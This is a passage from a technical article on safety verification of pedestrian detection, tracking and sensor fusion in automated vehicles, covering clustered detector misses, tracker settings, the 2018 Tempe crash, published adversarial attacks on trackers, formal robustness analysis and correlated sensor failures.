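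Retention age shows the same effect for existing tracks. At 10 frames a second, an hour with a pedestrian in view contains 36,000 frames. The table gives the expected number of times per hour that the tracker deletes the pedestrian's track because a streak of misses has reached the retention age.

| Retention age | Independent misses | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3,240 | 360 |
| 3 frames | 32 | 292 |
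| 5 frames | 0.3 | 236 |
| 10 frames | 0.000003 | 139 |
| 30 frames | practically 0 | 17 |

At a retention age of one frame, clustered misses do less harm than independent ones, because the same number of misses makes fewer streaks. From three frames upward, they do more harm. An engineer who assumes independence would set the age to 5 frames and expect one track deletion every three hours. Under the two-state model, getting below one deletion an hour takes a retention age of 57 frames. A pedestrian who has left the road would then stay on the planner's list for 5.7 seconds.

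### What recorded gaps look like

One recording gives enough detail to test the model. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) presents a person tracker for small drones and compares it with YOLOv8n, an ordinary single-frame detector, on a 57-second video of someone walking through scrubland. YOLOv8n reported a person in 72% of the 1,697 frames. Its detections had 88 gaps, totalling 15.7 seconds. Three gaps lasted longer than a second, and the longest lasted 2.4 seconds.

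With independent misses at the same rate, there would have been about 340 gaps with a mean length of 1.4 frames. The actual mean was 5.3 frames, so the chance that another miss follows a miss is about 1 − 1/5.3 = 0.81. The two-state model with this value matches the number of gaps and their mean length, but it predicts only 0.2 gaps longer than a second, when there were three. It gives the 2.4-second gap a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. Real gaps seem to come in at least two kinds, brief flickers and long runs of misses, and the long ones are the dangerous ones for a braking system.

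This is a single video without labels. Some of the gaps may be moments when something hid the walker, and a box anywhere in the frame counts as a detection. The walker was also small in the picture most of the time. The fitted 0.81 shouldn't go into a calculation about cars.

The two-state model is a very small example of a perception error model, a statistical stand-in for the detector that produces misses, false boxes and position errors with realistic rates and timing. Engineers use such models to run a tracker or planner through many simulated encounters without generating camera images. Fitting one for misses takes four steps:

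1. Mark each labelled pedestrian as found or missed in every frame in which she is visible, using the boxes that remain after post-processing.
2. Count how often a miss follows a miss and how often a miss follows a detection.
3. Repeat the count for separate bands of distance, lighting and partial occlusion, because a single average would hide the difference between a pedestrian at 10 m and one at 40 m.
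4. Generate streaks from the model and compare their lengths, including the longest, with those in encounters that played no part in the fit.

The drone video would fail the fourth step. One fix is to add a third state for long blind spells. Another is to replay whole recorded sequences of found and missed frames instead of generating new ones, which preserves the clustering but can't produce a streak longer than any in the recordings.

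### False alarms cluster too

Confirmation rules are mainly for removing false boxes, and the drone study tested this on footage without people. Before its tracker locks on to a person automatically, it needs three consecutive detections in a consistent position, and a second network must then classify the movement over 16 frames as human. At a score threshold of 0.3, the detector alone produced 0.34 false boxes per frame, and filtering its output with the second network reduced this to 0.17. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter reduced the rate from 0.012 to 0.004.

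Jafari and colleagues point out that per-frame counts overstate the effect of false boxes on the system, because a false box has to persist before the drone follows it. Their system test supports this. On 13 ten-second clips, which would contain about 1,300 false boxes at that rate, the tracker proposed 35 locks, and the second network accepted 24 of them.

The reported rate is about 720 false locks an hour, or one every five seconds, though the clips total 130 seconds, which would make it about 665. Two minutes of video is a small sample, and footage of swaying vegetation had three to four times as many false boxes as the other test videos. In the product, the operator taps the person to follow, so a false first lock of this kind wouldn't occur.

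Independent false boxes could hardly have produced 35 proposed locks. Suppose a "consistent position" covers 1% of the image. The chance of a false box in one frame with a match in each of the next two is then about 0.34 × (0.34 × 0.01)², or 4 in a million, and we would expect 0.02 locks from the clips. But something like a moving bush produces a box in the same place again and again. In the table of rules above, a lamp post with a false-box rate of 0.05 passes the 3-of-3 rule with a probability of 0.00013, assuming independent frames. If each false box instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, and the rule removes only about a third of the false alarms.

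The second filter, a motion network, had the same problem. Jafari and colleagues expect the detector and the motion network to fail nearly independently, so that the combined false-alarm rate approaches the product of their separate rates. The motion network halved the false boxes per frame, but it accepted 24 of the 35 proposed locks, or 69%. The false boxes that survive three frames are probably the ones that move most like a person. Multiplying the pass rates of two filters is therefore risky unless the second has been tested on what the first lets through.

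### A three-frame rule under injected noise

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, tested a persistence rule for deciding when a track is lost. Their system tracks an object's position and orientation, and in every frame a network scores how likely it is that the tracker has lost the object. When the system declares a loss, it searches for the object again. One version decides frame by frame. The other smooths the score with α = 0.9 and declares a loss only when the smoothed score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row.

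In one test, random noise was added to the score for two or three frames in sequences where the tracker was still on the right object. The frame-by-frame version wrongly declared the object lost in 80.5% to 89.4% of the sequences, compared with 2.2% to 2.8% for the other version.

The improvement is large, but the noise may not be the main reason for it. The threshold allows 5% of the scores for correctly tracked objects to exceed it. If frames were independent, a trigger checked on every frame at that rate would fire at least once in 79% of 30-frame sequences, even without added noise. This would explain why the failure rate barely depended on the number of noisy frames, but it is only a possible explanation because the description of the test doesn't give the sequence length.

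The test also doesn't separate the effect of the smoothing from that of the three-frame rule, and it doesn't measure how late the system detects a real loss. The delay can be calculated from the formulas. If the score jumps to a new level and the threshold is halfway between the old level and the new one, the smoothed score crosses the threshold at the seventh frame and the system declares the loss at the ninth. At 10 frames a second, the system would follow the wrong thing for most of a second.

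Deng and colleagues also ran the complete system on videos from which they removed each frame independently with probability 0.1. They covered part of the object in some of the remaining frames, again independently. Average recall was 67.9% with loss detection and 50.1% without it. Because the test uses the independent model from the start of this section, a ten-frame interruption almost never occurs in it.

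### When the neighbouring frames are wrong as well

Filtering over time can only help if some frames are right. Onal and Chen (2026), in *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video*, looked for bees, bumblebees, hoverflies and moths in images that each came with the five preceding frames. They linked detections of the same insect across the six frames and tried several ways of using the earlier ones, such as averaging the scores. Even the best variant, which raised each score towards the highest among that insect's earlier detections, lowered mAP from 0.8866 to 0.8863 and increased the number of detections from 17,637 to 36,174. Under a second scoring method that the team wrote to resemble the competition's, the score fell from 0.834 to 0.826.

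These scores come from images used to train the network. The same detector scored 0.405 on the competition's hidden test set, and the team never submitted a temporal variant. A drop of 0.0003 on training images is not evidence that filtering is harmful.

In Onal and Chen's error analysis, the detector classified 79 of 95 hoverflies correctly. If errors were independent from frame to frame, it would almost certainly have classified each of the other 16 correctly in at least one of the five earlier frames, since the chance of five errors at that rate is about 1 in 7,000. By their criteria, only one of the 16 had earlier detections that could have corrected the error, because a hoverfly that looks like a bee in one frame usually looks like one in the others. Onal and Chen conclude that filtering after detection can't create evidence that no frame contains, and suggest a network that combines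 image features from several frames before classifying the insect.

For a safety case, the share of errors that neighbouring frames could have corrected is a better measure than the change in mAP. It is easy to calculate from any labelled video, and it shows whether to work on the tracker or the detector.

### Two very different trackers with the same score

The rules' settings affect benchmark results considerably. In *Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines*, Adžemović (2026) kept the detector fixed and used search programs to tune four trackers on two public datasets, one of dancers and one of team sports. The trackers were scored with HOTA, which combines detection accuracy with the consistency of identities over time, on a scale up to 100. Tuning raised SORT's score on the dance validation videos from a published 47.8 to 53.7. Bewley and colleagues had set SORT to keep unmatched tracks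 for one frame, while the tuned versions kept them for 25 to 43 frames. The searches also changed the score thresholds, so keeping tracks longer accounts for only part of the gain.

On the sports videos, two searches found the same best score for ByteTrack with very different settings:

| Setting or result | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Score needed to start a track | 0.38 | 0.68 |
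| Confirmation setting | 0 | 3 |
| Retention age in frames | 6 | 30 |
| HOTA | 78.85 | 78.85 |
| Identity switches | 629 | 625 |

In a car running at 10 frames a second, these two trackers would behave very differently. The first would accept a new pedestrian at once, even with a low score, and delete the track after 0.6 seconds without a match. The second would wait for further matches before accepting the pedestrian, and would keep the track for 3 seconds without a match. Their HOTA scores hardly differ because a delay of a few frames at the start of a long track changes the total very little, but the braking requirement depends almost entirely on those first frames.

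The scores also benefit from clean-up that a car can't do. Before scoring, Adžemović's program fills gaps of up to 10 or 20 frames by drawing a straight line between the detections on either side, which requires waiting for the later detection. It also removes every track shorter than 20 frames in the dance videos, or 10 in the sports videos. A short false track therefore doesn't lower the benchmark score, although it could already have made a car brake. The settings also don't transfer perfectly between sets of videos. On the sports test set, the four tuned trackers scored 6 to 9 points lower than on the validation videos used to tune them.

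A team can use the same kind of search for a vehicle by changing the objective. The search could minimise late reports over labelled encounters while limiting false tracks per hour, and score only what the tracker reports at the time.

### From a rate per frame to a rate per hour

Aviation states its safety targets per flight hour, so claims about a detector's per-frame performance have to be converted to that unit. For example, Daedalean claimed on an April 2023 product page that its system for detecting other aircraft without relying on their transponders tracks more than 95% of all intruders with less than one false positive per hour. Neither figure is a rate per frame.

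A system that processes 10 frames a second processes 36,000 an hour. If the limit is one false track per hour, a false track may begin in at most 1 frame in 36,000, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per frame. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that false boxes can appear at only one place in the image and that the tracker needs boxes in three consecutive frames to start a track.

- If false boxes are independent, a false track begins at a rate of about f³, where f is the chance of a false box per frame. The detector can have an f of up to 0.03.
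- If each false box has an 80% chance of being followed by another, runs begin at a rate of 0.2f and 64% of them reach three frames. The rate is 0.128f, so f can be at most 0.0002.

Changing only the assumption about neighbouring frames changes the detector's permitted error rate by a factor of about 140. A per-hour figure is therefore hard to assess unless the report states that assumption and the data behind it.

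EASA has studied these questions with Daedalean. Aviation Today (2021) says their second joint report explains methods for developing and verifying neural networks in avionics. The edition titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) has a separate section on integrating a network with classical filtering and tracking. Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) also has separate headings for the network's performance, the filtering of the aircraft's estimated position and the tracking of the runway. Separating the stages makes sense because each needs its own evidence, but the dependence between frames affects all of them.

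Developers have some freedom in how they argue from frame failures to track failures. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for AI-based systems, such as defining the AI component's operating conditions, but that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them. An applicant who multiplies frame probabilities would have to justify doing so.

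For moderate targets, counting false tracks over hours of operation can avoid the assumption. If false tracks occur at random times, observing none in three hours shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per hour, however the frames depend on each other. Showing that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a false track, so for rare failures a calculation from frames is hard to avoid.

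## Checking the tracker together with the detector

The track calculations so far have considered only whether the detector finds or misses the object in each frame. The detector can also find the object but put the box in the wrong place. Because the tracker carries its position and velocity estimates forward, one misplaced box can distort the output for many frames after the detector has recovered. Whether it does depends on later frames and the tracker's matching rules, so you can't tell by testing the detector alone.

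### How a wrong box outlasts its frame

The Kalman filter in the first worked example tracked position only. Trackers such as SORT also estimate velocity, and each matched detection corrects both. Suppose a tracker changes its position estimate by half the gap between the predicted and detected positions, and its velocity estimate by 0.3 of that gap per frame. A pedestrian whose box is 60 pixels wide stands still. In one frame, the detector puts the box 20 pixels too far right. The position estimate moves by 10 pixels, and the velocity estimate goes from 0 to 6 pixels per frame.

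- If the detector puts her in the right place in the next frames, the estimate recovers. After three correct detections it is within 2 pixels of her.
- If the detector misses her in the next four frames, the tracker keeps moving her to the right. In the fifth frame the predicted box is 10 + 5 × 6 = 40 pixels away from her. A correct detection then has an IoU of 20/100, or 0.2, with the predicted box, and a tracker that requires at least 0.3 rejects the match.

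After the rejected match, the old track's empty box drifts across the image until the track reaches its retention age. The real pedestrian needs a new track, which must itself reach the confirmation count. Neither error would have caused this alone. Without the shifted box, the predicted position would still be correct after four misses. Both errors could therefore pass a test that checked position errors and miss streaks separately.

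A proof about one frame doesn't rule this out either. A 60-pixel box shifted by 20 pixels has an IoU of 40/80 with the true box, which just meets the usual requirement of at least 0.5. Even if a proof limits the shift in every frame, the track's error can exceed that limit. If each box can be up to 20 pixels off in either direction and every detection still matches, the worst sequence of errors puts this tracker's position estimate about 30 pixels off. In that sequence, the boxes are too far to one side for several frames and then too far to the other. The tracker estimates a velocity from this apparent movement, which carries the track past the detections.

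The filter's estimate of its uncertainty can also be too low. A Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors are independent noise with a known variance, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) points out. Averaging ten independent measurements with a variance of 8 gives an estimate with a variance of 0.8. If glare shifts the box by the same amount in all ten frames, the variance stays at 8, and the true standard deviation is 2.8 pixels instead of the calculated 0.9. Some trackers use this uncertainty to decide how far a detection may be from the prediction and still match, so they may reject correct detections when the estimate is too low.

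### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test an automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat. The most detailed public account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

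The software combined data from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras, and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used the class to assign a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane, and combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. When an object's class changed, the software no longer used those earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static.

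| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | First detection, about 107 m ahead |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | No earlier positions available |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | Class changed, so no earlier positions |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane | Each change removes the earlier positions again |
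| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Car plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around is no longer possible; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

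Counting missed detections would not have revealed the problem, because the system tracked the woman until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would cross the car's lane until she was almost in front of it.

Discarding her earlier positions was only part of the fault. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her class had stayed the same long enough for the software to use her movement history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Following the lane is a reasonable goal for a vehicle or a bicycle but wrong for someone walking across the road. The software also had no goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from her measured velocity, but only if it kept detecting her and classifying her as a pedestrian.

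The system's design limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 m to stop, and the Volvo was that far away about 2.3 seconds before impact. A correct path prediction at any time in the first 3.3 seconds after detection would therefore have left enough time to stop.

#### One second without braking

If avoiding a collision required harder braking than those limits allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the suppression began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

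The car travelled about 19 m during the suppression. When the suppression ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision by braking within the limits, and the design did not allow full braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

Suppression acted like another confirmation rule after the tracker, and its delay counts against the same time limit. In the braking example, the tracker has 14 frames to report a pedestrian. At 10 frames a second, a one-second delay would use 10 of them, and a requirement that covers only the tracker's output would leave out this delay.

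#### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking increase faster, by up to 20 m/s² per second.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The system classified the woman correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time, which prevented the crash. The simulation is weak evidence about the effect of any single change. Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers already knew, and the new software classified the woman correctly, so the rule about reclassified objects may not have mattered. Uber also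 reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

#### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, rather than the software. It attributed this failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

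The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that occurs when people monitor a system that rarely fails. They also included the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

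Uber had also removed two layers of protection. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one and switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

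The crash is therefore a poor example of a death caused by the tracker alone. The NTSB expected errors in a developmental system and criticised Uber for not managing them. But the perception fault would have existed even with an attentive operator, and a test that followed one pedestrian through the detector, the tracker and the path prediction could have found it. Borg and colleagues' requirements for SMIRK would not have covered this fault, because they count misses, false positives and position errors.

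### Errors chosen to mislead a tracker

Research on attacks shows that errors in a few frames can do serious damage when an adversary chooses them. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe their work as the first attack on a complete camera pipeline for self-driving cars. Earlier attacks had only tried to hide objects from the detector.

Hiding an object from a tracker is difficult because the tracker keeps the object's track for some time after the detector stops seeing it. Jia and colleagues used settings recommended at the time for a camera running at 30 frames a second, which confirm a track after 6 detections and delete it after 60 frames without one. An attack with an independent 98% chance of hiding the object in each frame would have only a 30% chance of hiding it for 60 frames in a row (0.98⁶⁰).

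Their attack made the detector report the box slightly to one side of the object for a few frames. The tracker matched the displaced box to the existing track and gave it a false velocity, as in the example at the start of this section. When the detector recovered, the object was too far from the predicted position to match, which had two effects:

- The old track kept moving for up to 60 frames, or 2 seconds, although nothing was there. A parked car could appear to pull out in front of the vehicle and cause an emergency stop.
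- The real object was missing from the tracker's list for 6 frames, or 0.2 seconds, while its new track reached the confirmation count. A car ahead could appear to leave the lane while it was still there.

The attack was tested on 20 video clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. It needed to alter two to three consecutive frames on average, and sometimes only one. With three altered frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while attacks on detection alone succeeded at most 25% of the time.

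The two effects differ in severity. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 2.8 m in the 0.2 seconds when the real object is missing, but almost 28 m in the 2 seconds when the false track can remain. A longer retention age can keep the false track even longer, so a team that raises it to tolerate clustered misses should check this side effect.

The 2019 result concerns a tracker design common at the time, which used a constant-velocity Kalman filter and IoU matching. In *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that, against ByteTrack, the same attack was much less successful than their own, especially in crowded scenes.

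#### Two people who swap tracks

Lin and colleagues' attack makes the tracker swap the tracks of two pedestrians whose paths cross in the image. They tested it on ByteTrack and on FairMOT, which also compares people's appearance, using three public sets of pedestrian videos. It succeeded more than 95% of the time and needed four altered frames on average. Attacks that hide people from the detector hardly reached a 90% success rate, even with 20 altered frames.

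A swap can last until the end of the video, because both tracks continue to receive good detections in every frame and nothing in the tracker's rules triggers a correction. By contrast, the tracker eventually deletes a track left without an object by a false velocity.

A monitor can miss an identity swap for the same reason. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require each new object's identity to still exist in the next two frames. This requirement holds throughout a swap because both identities remain in the stream. Detecting a swap takes reference labels that identify each real person.

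For braking, a swap probably matters less than a drifting track, because both people stay on the list in roughly the right places and the velocity estimates adjust within a few frames. The danger is greater if the planner uses a longer history to judge who is about to step into the road. If one pedestrian has stood at the kerb for five seconds while the other has been walking towards the road, a swap makes the tracker assign each pedestrian's history to the other.

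Both studies chose errors deliberately, so their success rates don't estimate how often trackers fail in ordinary traffic. Similar errors can arise without an attacker. A detector's box can jump sideways when NMS switches from one candidate to another, and people's paths often cross in a camera image. A safety case that excludes attacks, as SOTIF does, still needs measurements of how often these errors occur.

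### Errors that a tracker absorbs

A tracker can also recover from errors that look serious in the detector. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, tested a system that follows a single vehicle in aerial video. Each image covers about 35 km², and the vehicles are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. The system works in four steps:

1. It aligns the previous four or five frames with the current one, builds a background image from them, and marks the pixels that have changed.
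2. One neural network decides whether each changed patch contains a moving vehicle. A second network locates the vehicles in complicated patches.
3. The tracker takes the detection nearest to the vehicle's predicted position, provided it lies within a limit that grows with the filter's uncertainty.
4. A Kalman filter updates the position and velocity. If no detection is close enough, it skips the update and its uncertainty grows.

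Sun and colleagues used a testing tool, DeepConcolic, to generate slightly altered images in which the networks miss vehicles. They altered one to four consecutive frames in tracks up to 30 frames long and compared each resulting track with the original.

Some altered tracks left the original permanently, while others returned to it. The size of the deviation depended on where in the track the errors fell. In one example, errors in frames 5 and 6 caused a larger deviation than errors in frames 11 and 12. More errors did not always cause a larger deviation. For instance, altering frames 9 and 10 moved a track further from the original than altering frames 9, 10 and 11.

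Sun and colleagues attribute that last result to uncertainty in the components other than the networks. The matching rule is one possible mechanism. When the networks miss the vehicle, the tracker may match a detection of another vehicle nearby and follow that vehicle instead. If the third frame has no detection close enough to match, the filter continues from its prediction, which may be closer to the original vehicle's true position. Testing the networks frame by frame would rank the three-frame failure as worse.

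The study shows example tracks in which these effects occur, but it gives no success rates, so we can't tell how often they occur. The system also differs from one in a car. It processes 1.25 frames a second, so a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 12 m between frames and may end up close to where another vehicle was. A user also selects the starting position, so the tests don't cover how the tracker confirms new tracks.

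### Robustness and resilience

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, turned this kind of test into an exhaustive search on the same aerial tracker. The team overlaps with Sun's. They distinguish two properties that people often treat as one:

- **Robustness** is the ability to keep delivering the expected function when something disturbs the input.
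- **Resilience** is the ability to keep operating, perhaps less well, and to recover after a disturbance.

Let dₖ be the distance between the tracker's estimates with and without the attack at step k, and let e be the last step of the track. An attack takes place between steps l and u. Its cost is the total size of the changes to the images. The two properties become optimisation problems:

robustness: find the smallest cost for which d₀ + d₁ + … + dₑ > ε₁

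resilience: find the smallest value of max(dₗ, …, dᵤ) for which dₑ > ε₂

The robustness problem is to find the smallest attack that pushes the track too far off over its whole length, and the resilience problem is to find the smallest peak deviation from which the track fails to return. The user sets a threshold for each in advance, and the property holds if the minimum is above it.

Robustness and resilience are independent properties. In one example from the study, the deviation stays within the limit at every step but keeps growing until the end, so the track is robust by that per-step limit but not resilient. In another, the deviation exceeds the limit at step 9, so the track is not robust, but it is resilient because the tracker later returns to the right vehicle.

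For a braking system, resilience is only useful if recovery is fast enough. In another of the study's examples, an attack on one step made the tracker jump to a vehicle in the opposite lane. The filter kept its direction of travel, so its next prediction moved away from the oncoming vehicle. The tracker was back on the right vehicle three steps after the jump, which is 2.4 seconds at 1.25 frames a second. The definition of resilience sets a final step but no limit in seconds, so anyone who adapts it for a car needs to choose the final step based on the stopping distance.

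#### Searching every possible track

The method relies on the tracker having few choices at each step. Given the current position, velocity and uncertainty, the next state depends only on which detection the tracker accepts. Huang and colleagues represent each possible state as a point and each acceptable detection as a transition to another state, which makes a tree of possible tracks.

Each transition has a weight, which is the total size of the image changes needed to force it. The tracker always takes the nearest detection, so an attacker who wants it to take the third nearest has to hide the two nearer ones. If hiding them takes changes of size 2 and 3, the transition has weight 5. The program builds the whole tree for the attacked steps, continues every track to the end without further attack, and then picks the best solution to each optimisation problem.

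The tree grows exponentially with the number of attacked steps. With four detections in range and the option of accepting none, each step has five possible outcomes, so three attacked steps give 5³ = 125 tracks and ten give almost 10 million. Huang and colleagues prove that the robustness problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof shows that it contains the knapsack problem of choosing the cheapest set of items that reaches a required total. They argue that the resilience problem is also NP-complete. Their experiments attack at most four steps at a time.

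In one scene, the attack covered steps 6 to 8 of a 20-step track. The track counted as robust if its deviations added up to no more than 120, an average of 6 per step, and as resilient if its final deviation was at most 1. The smallest attack that broke the robustness limit measured 6.81 on the study's scale for image changes. Every track in the tree with a peak deviation below 53.65 returned to the right vehicle, but one that peaked at 53.65 did not.

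A higher attack cost doesn't always mean more damage. In another scene, an attack with a cost of 10.47 hid the three nearest detections, and one with a cost of 20.58 also hid a fourth. The deviation grew only a little, because the tracker rejects any detection outside its search range. For a given state, an engineer can list the tracker's possible errors in advance, but can't do the same for a detector's raw output.

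#### How far the guarantee goes

Huang and colleagues describe a threshold below 6.81 as a guarantee that no attacker can succeed with a change smaller than the threshold. The search through the tracks is exhaustive, but the sizes of the changes come from two attack algorithms, DeepFool and DeepConcolic, which don't necessarily find the smallest change that hides a detection. A better algorithm could hide the same vehicle with a smaller change, so the true value could be below 6.81. Huang and colleagues list the choice of algorithm as a source of uncertainty. A sound verifier could fix this by proving a lower limit on the change needed to hide each detection, and the rest of the method would stay the same.

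The study's definition sums the costs over the attacked steps, but its pseudocode also divides that sum by the length of the attack. Anyone who compares the study's 6.81 with another result needs to know which version produced the 6.81.

The model covers only hidden detections. Huang and colleagues leave out detections in slightly wrong positions, arguing that existing control methods deal with them. Jia and colleagues' attack uses this kind of error, so a tracker could pass this verification and still acquire a false velocity from a displaced box. Extending the tree to displaced boxes would be harder because a box can move by any amount, so there would be infinitely many transitions. One way to handle this would be to represent positions as intervals, as in the proofs about IoU.

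The result also holds only for one recorded track in one scene. A different vehicle, or the same vehicle in heavier traffic, requires a new search.

#### Using the failures to improve the tracker

Huang and colleagues used the failing tracks to suggest two design changes. One is a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when the filter's uncertainty increases from one step to the next, which happens when no detection is close enough to accept. An attacker who hides everything near the vehicle would set it off, but so would an ordinary missed detection, and a car that reacted to every such alarm would brake far too often. The monitor can also miss a jump to the wrong vehicle, because the filter still has a detection to accept.

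The other change is to track the neighbouring vehicles as well, each with its own Kalman filter. The program assigns each detection to at most one track. If the networks miss the main vehicle, the detection of its neighbour goes to the neighbour's track instead of pulling the main vehicle's track away. Huang and colleagues report that the improved design is more robust and tracks just as precisely.

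Trackers for driving, such as SORT, follow every object and so already assign each detection to one track. The single-vehicle results therefore probably overstate the risk of a track jumping to a neighbour, though the swaps reported by Lin and colleagues show that some risk remains.

Another approach is to leave the large networks unverified and check their output against a model that can be verified. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) does this for aircraft approaching a runway. It encodes the geometry of the camera and the runway as a small neural network with hand-chosen weights, and uses this network to compute the set of aircraft positions consistent with the image. A filter compares this set with the estimates from the unverified networks and outputs a position with a certified error bound. The approach depends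 on knowing exactly what the runway looks like from every position, and no comparable model exists for a pedestrian.

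## Checking what sensor fusion adds

A second sensor can catch a detector's errors if it doesn't make the same ones. A camera may fail in the dark, where radar still works, and radar can miss small moving objects that a camera shows clearly. A verifier has to check how often both sensors fail together and the rule that settles their disagreements, because the benefit of combining them depends on these. More sensors don't fix faults in later stages. In the Tempe crash, for example, the car hit a woman whom radar and lidar had both detected.

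### Where the sensors' data meet

| What the system combines | How it works | Does each sensor have its own detector to verify? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | One network processes, for example, a camera image with lidar points projected onto it | No |
| Learned features | Each sensor's data passes through its own layers, and shared layers turn the merged features into boxes | No, because the last layers are shared |
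| Finished detections | Each sensor's detector outputs its own objects, and a rule matches and merges them | Yes, but the rule needs verifying too |

With raw-data or feature fusion, a proof that varies only the image holds only for the recorded lidar scan used in the proof. To cover both sensors, the perturbation set has to include simultaneous changes to the image and the scan. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) classifies a single network that processes all the sensors as non-redundant, so the redundancy it considers comes from separate networks or separate sensor channels.

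Open-source driving software commonly fuses finished detections because this is simple, according to *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). This design is also the easiest to analyse, since each detector has its own miss rate.

### When both sensors miss

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss a pedestrian with probability 0.01. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the pedestrian with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose a tenth of each detector's misses share a cause, such as heavy rain.

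1. The shared cause makes both sensors miss with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
2. Each sensor also misses for reasons of its own with probability 0.009. Both do so by coincidence with probability 0.009² = 0.000081.
3. The total is about 0.0011, or 11 times the figure for independent misses.

The shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the joint misses. If better training halved each sensor's own misses, the total would fall only to 0.00102.

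Two sensors' misses can be correlated even if neither sensor affects the other. Suppose heavy rain falls 1% of the time, and each sensor misses half of all pedestrians in heavy rain and 0.5% in other weather, for an overall miss rate of about 1%. If the sensors miss independently within each kind of weather, both miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005², or about 0.0025. That is about 25 times the probability if their misses were independent overall, which is 0.01² = 0.0001.

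Assuming that sensors miss objects independently greatly reduces the testing needed. Showing with 95% confidence that joint misses are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a joint miss. If the sensors were known to be independent, each would only need a miss rate below 1 in 100, which takes about 300 encounters without a miss. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this way of dividing a target between sensors, but says the developer must either verify independence or include the dependence in the statistical model. It suggests the beta-binomial distribution as one model for dependent errors. If each sensor misses 1 in 100 objects and the correlation between their misses is 0.1, this model gives a joint miss rate of 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 under independence.

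### Accepting either sensor's report, or requiring both

If a system accepts an object when either sensor reports it, the system misses only what both sensors miss, but it raises the false alarms of both. Requiring both sensors to report the object has the opposite effect. The table is for sensors that each have a miss rate of 0.01 and a 0.01 chance of reporting an object in an empty lane. In the "tenth shared" columns, a tenth of each sensor's errors have a common cause.

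| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, tenth shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
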